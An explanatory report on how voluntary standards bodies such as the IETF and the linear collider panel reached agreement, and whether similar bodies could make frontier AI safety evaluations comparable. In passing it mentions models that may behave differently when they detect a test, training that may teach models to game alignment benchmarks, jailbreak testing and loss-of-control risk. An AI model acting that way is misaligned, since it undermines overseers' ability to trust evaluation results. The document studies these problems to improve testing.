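# How Non-Binding Technical Bodies Reach Agreement, and Whether They Could Align AI Safety Testing

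## What non-binding technical bodies are, and what AI developers test differently

A non-binding technical body issues designs, standards or recommendations that its members have no legal duty to follow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, is a well-known example. Its volunteers write the specifications that let computers from different makers exchange data, and equipment vendors and network operators choose whether to adopt them. The IETF says it does not "control, or even patrol" the Internet. Comparable bodies work in particle physics, medicines, banking and measurement science, and some have got rivals to accept a single design or test method. Companies that build advanced AI have a similar problem. Several of them test their models for the same dangers in different ways, and outsiders mostly cannot compare the results.

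Much of what such bodies produce consists of standards. A standard is a documented specification or method meant for repeated common use, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The formal definition, which Croatia's national standards body HZN reproduces, also requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes a standard more simply: for anyone who wants to do a certain thing, "this is the description of how to do it". The IETF does not try to make anyone use its standards, and asks only that people who claim to follow one actually do so.

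A treaty organisation works differently, because states that join one accept legal obligations. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that breaks its rules can face a formal complaint from another member. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade deals separately with mandatory product regulations, voluntary product standards and conformity assessment, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. Conformity assessment means checking, by audit, test or certificate, that someone follows a standard or regulation. A regulator holds legal power within one jurisdiction. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can keep a new airliner out of passenger service until the design passes. A trade association serves its member firms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is close to this type, although it also publishes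 technical guidance.

These categories can overlap. In *Private standards*, the International Organization for Standardization leaves regulation and treaties to governments and treaty organisations, but notes that a regulation can incorporate the text of a voluntary standard. The standard then becomes binding under the authority of the government that adopted it.

### Four things a body might align

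Testers can agree on vocabulary, on the test method, on the acceptance threshold (the result that counts as worrying or reassuring), or on the action that follows a result. AI testers have not settled even the vocabulary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses "evaluation" for a set of tests given to a model, and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing exercise. The Network also writes "capability elicitation" where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes "performance optimisation".

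AI companies already have a common outline for the other three. Many of them publish a frontier AI framework, a policy for handling severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a framework names the key risks, sets capability thresholds, includes assessments of whether a model has reached them, and calls for extra safeguards once it has. Every member of the Forum has published one that lists advanced cyber threats. Under this outline, each company can still choose its own tests and numbers.

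Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. Suppose two developers run an identical virology test and both models score 40%. If one company set its threshold at 35% and the other at 50%, the first holds its model back and the second releases its model. Or both might promise to act once a model gives "meaningful help" to a novice, but measure that help with unrelated tests. Often the threshold is missing. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main criticism is that the companies usually do not explain why their results, many of which look strong, indicate safety.

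### How developers test a model

An evaluation is a set of tasks and scoring rules used to measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Safety testing is evaluation for potential harm. The most relevant companies here are frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level available. They use four broad kinds of test.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Some are written questions, such as asking what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Others are practical, such as "capture the flag" exercises in computer security, where the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Safeguard tests check how well developers' protections stop a model from giving harmful help. Testers act as attackers and try to get past these protections, which is known as jailbreaking. Tests of behavioural tendency, or propensity, measure how likely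 a model is to act in a certain way, such as deceiving its user, when it could do otherwise. Propensity tests are difficult to run because a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test.

In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to the model and another group only ordinary resources such as internet search, then compare how well each performs a task related to the harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such controlled trial, which Anthropic ran for its Claude 4 models on bioweapons acquisition and planning. Uplift studies come closest to answering the question most people care about, which is whether a model would help someone cause harm, but they need human participants, so a developer cannot rerun them overnight for each new version.

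One kind of test result does not substitute for another. A model that knows a great deal of virology but refuses to share it scores high on capability, and its safeguards also work.

Whichever kind of test a developer picks, it must then decide on an evaluation protocol, which is the full set of choices about how to run the evaluation. Each choice can change the score.

| Choice | What the evaluator decides | Why the score moves |
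|---|---|---|
| Items | Which questions or tasks to include, and in what answer format | Picking one right answer from a list is easier than finding all of them |
| Prompts | How to word and lay out the instructions | A poor prompt causes misreadings and refusals that look like inability |
| Tools | Whether the model can run code, search the web or keep notes | Tools open up tasks that the bare model cannot do, and web access may let it look up the answers |
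| Attempts | How many tries to allow, and whether the best, the average or the most common result counts | Extra tries raise a best-result score |
| Reasoning effort | How much working the model may do before it answers | More working generally helps, at greater cost |
| Safeguards | Whether to leave protections on or switch them off | With protections on, refusals can hide what the model knows |
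| Scoring | Whether a fixed rule, a person or another AI model marks the answers, and against what criteria | Strict and lenient markers grade the same answer differently |

Before measuring a model's abilities, evaluators usually try to bring them out, for example by improving the model's prompts or tools. This work, called elicitation, complicates any plan to impose one protocol on everybody. The Network advises evaluators to always hold scoring criteria and graders constant across models, but prompts and settings may need to vary. If the aim is to find out what a model could do at its best, using a prompt that suits one company's model may understate a rival's abilities. A common method might therefore have to specify how much effort each tester must put into elicitation, but not the exact wording of the prompts.

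### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts is the clearest example of how widely two honest results can differ. If a model solves a certain task 30% of the time, a developer that allows one attempt reports 30%. Another developer allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any succeeds. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.028, so this developer reports 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. In general, with a success rate of p and k independent attempts, the figure is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which evaluators call pass@k.

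A reader who knows about the difference still cannot correct for it from the headline number alone. The correction requires task-by-task results, because the formula applies to one task at a time. For example, a model might average 30% on the first try across 100 tasks. If it has a 30% chance of solving each task, ten attempts raise the score to about 97%. If it always solves the same 30 tasks and never solves the other 70, the score stays at 30% after ten attempts.

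The right number of attempts depends on the threat being tested. A hacker can try ten times and will usually know when a break-in has worked, so pass@10 is a reasonable measure of that threat. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is sound, so a single attempt is probably a better measure. Developers vary the scoring rule from test to test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one company used pass@12 for capture-the-flag exercises, often pass@1 for tests of self-improvement, and "consensus@32" for multiple-choice questions on biological risk, which scores the model's most common answer out of 32. Another company used pass@5 for long-form virology, and the paper lists no tests for several others.

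Reasoning effort can matter as much. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the security firm Irregular tested recent models on their private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in the institute's runs. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold. The finding covers hacking, and other results suggest that it may not hold for all software engineering. The institute adds that only some organisations report the limits they set, so readers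 often cannot tell whether a model scored poorly because it is weak or because its budget was too small.

### Published results that do not line up

The best-documented case concerns biology. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a report on a new model (o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and all three reports included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reviews the reports using STREAM, a 28-point checklist for reporting such tests that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts.

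OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single right answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify every right answer, and tested both models with it. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had perhaps reached a ceiling, hiding a nine-point gain in a skill with obvious potential for misuse. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. But anyone who compared o3's 59% with another model's score in the harder format would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

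The reports also omitted different information. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology result but no human expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Readers could not use the scores of SecureBio's experts to fill Google's gap, because those experts had taken the harder version of the test and Google's model the easier one. Reed and colleagues found no report that fully described its elicitation or stated concretely what result would overturn its conclusions. OpenAI also changed another biology test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. It disclosed the change clearly, which helps readers understand the score, but the score still cannot be compared with scores on the original test.

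Elsewhere, developers' tests overlap too little to compare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tabulated reported results for seven prominent models on nine public benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, and most of the entries were empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. Nearly all the same developers reported results on a shared set of general capability benchmarks, so they can evidently converge on common tests when they want to. Companies with empty entries still test for safety internally, but they rarely publish the results on a common scale.

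Developers have disclosed more since then, but the problem remains. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 developer reports in September 2026, about 476,000 words including supporting material, and found little clean evidence for comparing models directly. Even when two companies reported the same benchmark, they could have used different reasoning effort, subsets of tasks, or software around the model. Results listed under one model name can also come from different versions. Some early comparisons of hacking ability put Anthropic's Mythos Preview level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains, some of those tests had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, and the version Anthropic gave to outside partners was much stronger.

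The disorder comes partly from carelessness and partly from models outgrowing the tests. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's AI agents passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts. Once the best models all score near the top, a benchmark no longer separates them, and developers write harder tests of their own. Some have their models look for flaws in real software, but Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the results depend on timing, tooling and luck, and that a flaw can't be reused as a fresh test once it has been disclosed. Any body that sets a common test has to expect it to become outdated quickly.

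### Who would use comparable results

Governments have the most direct need to know whether developers' test results are comparable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the frameworks of twelve developers and observes that legislation now uses such frameworks as a reference. An official who reads that two models are both "below threshold" has to know whether the companies measured the same thing, or risk being too strict with one and too lax with the other. Hospitals and banks choosing between models face a similar problem, with less access and fewer specialists. Developers would also like to know whether a competitor's good result reflects a safer model or an easier test, apart from anything they might gain by agreeing on a method.

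Auditors need common methods for their work to mean much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as third parties evaluating developers "against relevant standards" and verifying their safety claims, and both tasks require something definite to check against. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. The difficulty is worst for loss of control, the danger that AI systems might work to escape human direction. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that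 it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game the benchmarks.

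## Why rivals adopt a common standard they could ignore

A voluntary standard can last if each firm would lose by abandoning it alone. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a simple way to check this. In the tables below, two rival firms each choose between two options, and each cell gives Firm 1's payoff, then Firm 2's. The numbers are illustrative.

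### When a mismatch hurts both sides

Suppose two equipment makers must choose a connector. Firm 1 has designed X and Firm 2 has designed Y, and customers want products that work together.

| | Firm 2 uses X | Firm 2 uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both have settled on X, Firm 2 earns 2. It would have preferred Y, but switching alone would leave it with 0. Firm 1 has even less reason to switch, so the agreement needs no inspector or court. The same is true if both settle on Y. Game theorists call each outcome an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by switching alone, and they call this game the battle of the sexes.

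*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives a general version of the payoffs in the table. Each firm gets B if the two choose different designs and C if they choose the same one, and the firm whose design is chosen gets an extra D. In the table, B is 0, C is 2 and D is 1. The agreement is self-enforcing as long as C is larger than B. D determines how hard the firms will fight over which design to choose. It can come from patents, a head start in development, or many existing customers whose equipment would be expensive to replace.

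A standards body can matter even without the power to enforce its standards, because a committee's approval may signal that its members intend to adopt the standard. A company that expects everyone else to adopt a standard has a good reason to adopt it too. Farrell and Simcoe cite some evidence that endorsements have an effect, since patents receive measurably more citations from later patents after a standards body endorses the technology.

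### When each side gains by cutting corners

Suppose two AI developers are each deciding how much effort to put into safety. Safety work costs money and slows releases, but an accident at either company would hurt both.

| | Firm 2 is careful | Firm 2 cuts safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm 1 cuts safety effort** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm 2 is careful, Firm 1 gets 3 from being careful and 4 from cutting corners. If Firm 2 cuts corners, Firm 1 gets 1 from being careful and 2 from cutting corners. Firm 1 does better by cutting corners in both cases, and Firm 2 faces the same choice, so both get 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The firms could sign a promise to be careful, but the promise alone would not change their payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for cutting corners would make being careful the better choice whatever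 the other firm did.

In an intermediate case, cutting alone pays 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid the less careful firm. Each firm now does best to be careful if its rival is careful (3 against 2) and to cut if its rival cuts (2 against 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If Firm 1 believes that Firm 2 will be careful with probability p, being careful pays Firm 1 an average of 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. That beats 2 only if p is above one half. If being the only careful firm paid 0 instead of 1, p would have to be above two thirds. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) notes that players can get stuck in the worse outcome. A promise without penalties can help in a stag hunt because it only has to make each firm more confident that the other will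 be careful.

Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how large the danger is and whether a second project adds to it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two parties deciding whether to let AI systems design ever better successors. Going ahead brings a party a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both. If a second project doubles the danger and r is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: both go ahead and end up with −1/2, instead of the 0 they would get by holding back. If one project is enough to cause all the damage and r is 3/2, the game is a stag hunt. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Once one of them lights candles, the other may as well do the same. If a second project doubles the danger but r is only 1/4, both go ahead and are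 better off for it. Rivals who disagree about the size of the risk may therefore also disagree about whether they need an agreement.

The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have the same feature. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual caution is better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%.

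### What repeated play changes

Developers release models repeatedly, so a firm that cuts corners today may be worse off later. Suppose that in the second table both firms are careful until either one cuts corners, and then both cut corners in every later round. The firm that cheats first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Let δ be the value the firm places now on a payoff of 1 in the next round. The later losses are then worth δ/(1 − δ), which at least equals the gain of 1 from cheating when δ is at least one half. Firms that care enough about the future can therefore stay careful without outside enforcement.

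They also have to notice cheating. If a rival takes n rounds to detect it, the cheat gains the extra 1 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/2. With four rounds of delay, δ has to be at least 0.84. If nobody ever detects the cheating, the threat does not deter it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a richer version in which two AI firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady speed g, where a firm's top speed is 1. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. Between these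 two values either can happen, as in a stag hunt. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Its width is (1 − g)β, so it would disappear if a rival's progress did not reduce a firm's profits. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs and so favours restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the model. In the middle range, restraint can now survive only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough, because otherwise a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lasting lead before the rival can respond. They suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise predicts that repeated renewal and better verification will make agreements on AI restraint easier. Fudenberg and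 Koh's model is stylised, with only two firms and a hazard that both know, and even when restraint is possible in the middle range, both firms may still race.

### Why agreement is slow even when everyone wants it

In the first table, both firms prefer any match to none, but each would like the other to give way. The winner could settle the matter by paying the loser, but standards bodies discourage such payments, as Farrell and Simcoe explain in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009; final version 2012). Payments could raise antitrust problems, and they would encourage companies to submit weak proposals in the hope of being bought off. If the firms also fail to compromise on the design, they can only hold out and wait.

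Economists call this contest a war of attrition, and Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, shows how to solve it. Let W be a firm's payoff from winning, L its payoff from conceding, and c its cost of delay per period, including staff time and postponed income. Holding out for a short time dt costs a firm c·dt. If the rival concedes at rate λ, there is a chance λ·dt that it gives way during that time, which would be worth W − L. If this benefit were larger than the cost, the firm would never concede, and if it were smaller, the firm would concede immediately. A firm is willing to do either only if the two are equal:

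c = λ(W − L), so λ = c/(W − L).

In a symmetric contest, both firms concede at rate λ, so the standoff ends at rate 2λ. The expected delay is 1/(2λ), or (W − L)/(2c).

With W − L = 10 and c = 1, each firm has roughly a 10% chance of conceding in any period, and the standoff lasts five periods on average. About one time in seven, it lasts more than ten. Each firm loses an average of 5 by waiting, which equals the value of an even chance of winning the extra 10, so on average neither does better than if it had conceded on the first day. If they had tossed a coin at the start, each would have expected 5 more.

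One firm may instead give in at once because it expects the other never will. Farrell and Simcoe think this is more likely when one company is the obvious leader, as IBM may once have been in computing.

Waiting may still be better than letting companies compete in the market to set the standard. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, where firms negotiate before making irrevocable choices, with a market, where firms coordinate only if one commits first and the others follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even when the delay is counted against it. A hybrid, in which firms negotiate but any of them may also go ahead alone, does better still.

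Delay can also help select the better proposal, which a coin toss would not do. Farrell and Simcoe assume that each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. The firm with the better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer and wins. The length of the delay depends on what they call vested interest, (W − L)/L, and approaches zero as vested interest does. When vested interest is large, the harm from delay can outweigh the benefit of choosing the better proposal, especially if both proposals are good, since the firms then wait a long time to settle a small difference. They also cite Simcoe's finding that the IETF made decisions more slowly where signs of vested interest were stronger.

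Their remedy is a neutral participant who cannot judge the proposals. This participant waits for weak proposals to drop out, then picks one of the survivors at random. An openly random choice might put off the companies that have to adopt the result, so in practice a committee could give neutral members a tie-breaking vote. Farrell and Simcoe add in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that a body can also start before companies have committed to rival designs, or standardise only the parts on which they can agree.

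### Measuring alike and acting alike

AI testers could align their vocabulary, test methods, thresholds or responses to results. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theory scenarios, links standard-setting to coordination games such as the battle of the sexes, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and capability races to the prisoner's dilemma. By that logic, agreeing on how to measure resembles the battle of the sexes and acting on the results resembles the stag hunt, but this is only partly true.

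Agreeing on vocabulary comes closest to pure coordination, since few companies care much which terms are chosen. But there may be no company willing to write the definitions. Besen and Saloner (1988), in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, observe that common terminology and systems of weights and measures benefit everyone a little, but no one enough to justify the effort of developing them. Governments usually have to step in, which is a reason for public institutes to write the glossaries for AI safety testing.

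For test methods, the first table fits only if a mismatch hurts the developers. An equipment maker loses sales if its product cannot connect to others, but an AI developer can still sell a model whose virology score cannot be compared with a rival's. Suppose each developer gets 2.5, instead of 0, when both keep their own tests. A developer that gets 2 under its rival's method would then do better to go back to its own, so the agreement would no longer be self-enforcing. Some companies have preferred incompatibility. Besen and Saloner report that IBM rejected a common specification for the business programming language COBOL because it wanted to avoid the competition that would follow. They add that standards bodies tend to describe their work as pure coordination, which leaves such cases out. For AI tests, buyers or regulators could make a mismatch hurt developers by disregarding results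 that they cannot compare.

A further objection is that developers gain from choosing the more flattering method. Before an agreement, this is a case of large D, in which each company pushes for the test that makes it look best and talks drag on. Companies can also shop around for a standards body. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model by Lerner and Tirole in which a technology's sponsor picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users.

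The objection has more force after an agreement, because a company can adopt the common test in name and manipulate it in practice. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had only a verbal agreement not to train on it. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), high scores are valuable enough that companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top a single benchmark. A device that departs from a network protocol fails to connect, so its maker soon finds out, but a company that manipulates a test still gets a score, often a better one. This kind of cheating benefits a company whatever its rivals do, as in the second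 table.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, however, a low score is convenient for the developer. A developer can use the agreed questions and scoring rules but put less work into elicitation, which saves money and may allow an earlier release. Outsiders will struggle to notice. So developers could probably align test items, scoring rules and the number of attempts without enforcement, provided they publish enough for others to check, but elicitation effort is harder to align. Where publishing details would be dangerous, Reed and colleagues suggest giving them in full to an independent third party, who could at least see how hard the developer tried.

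Thresholds begin as the first kind of problem and can turn into the second. A threshold doesn't constrain anyone while every model is far below it, but once a model gets close, it determines which developer has to delay a product. Farrell and Simcoe find that firms will often agree to choose between proposals by coin toss before they know how good their own are, but that those with strong proposals object once they know. Similarly, developers can probably agree on thresholds more easily before they know who will reach them first.

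Action is the hardest to align. A developer that holds back a model while its rival releases one loses customers, and a shared test doesn't change that. The test can help indirectly, by making each side more confident that the other is being careful or by exposing a breach sooner. But the more a result matters, the harder companies will fight over the test. If a bad score means a delayed release, the choice of method partly determines who gets delayed, so W − L grows. If it rises from 10 to 40 while c stays at 1, the expected standoff grows from 5 periods to 20. A body that wants quick agreement on methods therefore has a reason to let someone else decide the consequences of a bad score.

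## Choosing between two designs by expert panel: the linear collider

In the early 2000s particle physicists had a dispute much like the one over connectors. Nearly all of them wanted the same new machine, but two groups of laboratories had spent more than ten years developing incompatible ways to build it. A panel of twelve physicists, which had no authority over any laboratory, was asked to choose between them. It recommended one of the two technologies in August 2004, seven months after its first meeting, and the laboratories that had developed the other then began working on the one it chose.

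The linear collider would fire electrons from one end of a long tunnel and positrons, their antimatter counterparts, from the other, so that they met head-on in the middle. Physicists wanted a collision energy of 500 GeV (billion electronvolts) at first and about twice that later. Physics Today's *Panel Chooses Superconducting Option for the International Linear Collider* (2004) put the cost at $5–7 billion, so nobody expected the world to build two.

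### Cold niobium or warm copper

Both designs accelerate particles with radio waves inside hollow metal cavities. At DESY, a laboratory in Hamburg, the international TESLA group had developed niobium cavities that run at 2 kelvin, just above absolute zero, where niobium has almost no electrical resistance. Teams led by SLAC in California and KEK in Japan had developed copper cavities that run at room temperature. Physicists called the two technologies cold and warm. The figures below are for a 500 GeV machine. The alignment tolerances come from Gamp's *On the Preference of Cold RF Technology for the International Linear Collider* (2005) and the rest from Loew's *Report from the International Linear Collider Technical Review Committee*.

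| | Cold (niobium) | Warm (copper) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency | 1.3 GHz | 11.4 GHz |
| Acceleration per metre | 23.8 million volts | 50 million volts |
| Length of the two accelerators together | 30 km | 13.8 km |
| Electric power for the whole site | 140 MW | 195 or 243 MW, depending on the version |
| Alignment tolerance of the cavities | about 0.5 mm | about 0.01 mm |

Niobium stops superconducting in a strong magnetic field, which limits how strongly a cold cavity can accelerate particles. To bring each beam to 250 GeV, the cold design needs about 10.5 km of cavities at 23.8 million volts per metre, and the warm design needs about 5 km at 50 million. Magnets and gaps add to both lengths. The warm design's length advantage would shrink at higher energies, because the cold team expected to make cavities with a higher voltage per metre. For the full 1,000 GeV, Physics Today gives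 40 km for the cold machine and 33 km for the warm one.

The warm design, which uses copper, wastes more electricity than the cold one. DESY's *Worldwide Consensus of Particle Physicists* (2004) reports that only about a third of the radio power reaches the beam in the warm design, compared with nearly all of it in the cold design.

Warm cavities are also much smaller, because they use radio waves of higher frequency, which are shorter. A passing bunch of particles leaves an electromagnetic disturbance, called a wakefield, that can push later particles off course. Gamp notes that the sideways part of the wakefield grows with the cube of the frequency. The warm frequency is about 8.8 times the cold one, so by this scaling the sideways wakefield is about 680 times as strong. The beams have to be only a few nanometres tall where they collide, so builders of the warm machine would have had to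 position its cavities about fifty times more precisely than those of the cold machine.

### Putting the rivals on common parameters

The International Committee for Future Accelerators (ICFA) took charge of the dispute. The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics created ICFA in 1976 to help countries collaborate on accelerators. It has sixteen members, mostly from the regions that do the most particle physics, and it cannot order a laboratory to do anything.

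ICFA first had the designs compared by a standard method. A technical review committee under Greg Loew of SLAC published the method in 1995, covering quantities such as power consumption and luminosity, the rate at which a collider can produce collisions. *The road to Beijing* (Calder and Jackson, 2004) counts this as the start of the process that led to the choice. ICFA reconvened the committee in 2001 to examine four designs, including the two leading ones, and told it to use common criteria, definitions and computer codes. A representative of each design sat on the steering committee and supplied a full description of that design.

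Common definitions mattered because an advertised peak luminosity, like an AI developer's headline score, can mislead. A collider that often breaks down produces few collisions even if its peak luminosity is high. The committee therefore multiplied the scheduled running time by the fraction of that time when the hardware works, the fraction of beam time that yields useful collisions, and the typical luminosity. In Loew's example, 6,500 scheduled hours with both fractions at 80% leave only 4,160 hours at the typical luminosity.

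Three working groups went through every machine part by part and raised about 120 research issues. The full committee sorted these into four grades of importance, from tests that would show whether a machine was feasible to work that would improve it or make it cheaper. The cold team had almost passed its feasibility test for 500 GeV, but the warm team still had to show that its cavities and its system for compressing radio pulses worked.

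Even so, the committee reported in February 2003 that it had found no insurmountable obstacle to either design. It had no mandate to compare costs or pick a winner. LBNL's *The Art and Science of Making a Major Technical Decision*, an abstract for a talk on the choice, says that several detailed studies had failed to reveal a preference. The choice still required a judgement about how to trade length against power, and risk against cost, which common measurements could inform but not settle.

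### Twelve panellists and a secret ballot

In November 2003 the International Linear Collider Steering Committee (ILCSC), which ICFA had set up the year before, appointed the International Technology Recommendation Panel to choose between the two designs. ILCSC's *Charge for the International Technology Recommendation Panel* (2003) told the panel to weigh scientific, technical, schedule and cost considerations and to report by the end of 2004. The committee called unanimity "highly desirable", explaining that funding agencies would collaborate on a global project only after seeing physicists unite around one technology.

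ICFA (2003) announced a panel of twelve members, four each from Asia, Europe and North America, with Barry Barish of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) as chair. Some had obvious ties to the competing laboratories, as Hirotaka Sugawara had directed KEK and Volker Soergel had directed DESY. ICFA was therefore balancing loyalties rather than excluding people who had them.

The panel, known as the ITRP, met six times in 2004, starting in January with a tutorial and planning session in England. In March it sent the laboratories a list of questions and proposed that they answer in writing (ITRP 2004). It visited DESY and SLAC in April and KEK in May, then deliberated at Caltech in June and in Korea in August. Barish told Calder and Jackson that the members read about 3,000 pages and set aside much of their normal work for about six months.

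The visits brought each side into contact with its rivals. Two DESY representatives attended the SLAC visit, according to an internal KEK report, *ITRP（International Technology Recommendation Panel）関係報告* (峠 [Toge], 2004). Experts from the cold side also gave the panel a memo listing five areas of concern about the warm design, including the reliability of its water and vacuum systems, the number of mechanical movers it needed to keep the beams narrow, and the use of the main tunnel as an emergency exit. Visitors asked whether SLAC's methods for suppressing vibration could improve the cold machine too. After questions about how often the warm cavities broke down with a beam in them, SLAC decided to measure this under the heaviest beam load it could manage. Toge advised KEK's team to answer the questions raised at SLAC in its own presentations a month later.

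Costs were harder to compare. The ITRP (2004) noted in June that DESY had based its estimate largely on figures from industry, while SLAC had relied on its experience with the components and on cost models for construction.

To organise its judgement, the panel drew up a matrix of about 40 items in six categories: the required scope and parameters, technical issues, cost, schedule, physics operation, and the wider effects on science, technology and society. At one point the members rated each technology in these categories by secret ballot, and the results consistently favoured the cold technology. Giorgio Bellettini, a member from Italy, told Calder and Jackson that a similar procedure led to the final decision. The panel held no formal vote, so it did not need the supermajority rules that some standards bodies use. Secrecy presumably made it easier for members to go against their own region's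 technology.

Bellettini also said that regional loyalties played no part. A participant satisfied with the outcome might be expected to say this, but the panel's report, as Gamp quotes it, names only Sugawara, the former head of KEK, as finding the arguments for the warm technology decisive. It attributes that view to none of the panel's seven other members from Asia and North America, where the warm technology's main laboratories were.

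The panel concluded that both technologies would work. It acknowledged that the warm design could reach a higher energy in a tunnel of the same length, and that some of its other systems were simpler. It also noted that the cold design's larger cavities made it less sensitive to ground motion, and that its main accelerator carried less risk. Barish added that the cold design's lower power consumption would save several hundred million dollars over the machine's life. The cold design also benefited from the XFEL, an X-ray laser that Germany had approved and that was going ahead whatever the panel decided. The XFEL would use almost the same cavities and provide prototypes, and industry was already learning to make the parts.

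The panel interpreted its task as recommending "a technology, rather than choosing a design". Its choice settled which cavities the collider would use but left the site and detailed design open. ICFA endorsed the recommendation unanimously and announced it to about 700 physicists in Beijing on 20 August.

### Why the losing laboratories went along

The change was painful for the warm teams. In Fermilab's *International Panel Recommends "Cold" Technology for Future Particle Accelerator* (2004), the laboratory's director, Michael Witherell, wrote that it would take "courage, effort and time" for people who had put their creative work into copper to commit to the other design. KEK's monthly report on accelerator work, *LC（リニアコライダー）加速器関係報告* (2004), says that the warm group had urgently begun discussing what to do next and faced many staffing and organisational problems.

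But the directors of SLAC, KEK and DESY had made clear throughout the panel's work that they were committed to the collider whichever technology won, as Barish (2005) recalls in *Director's Corner*. They made this commitment while each side could still hope to win, much as firms in Farrell and Simcoe's model accept a neutral choice more readily early on.

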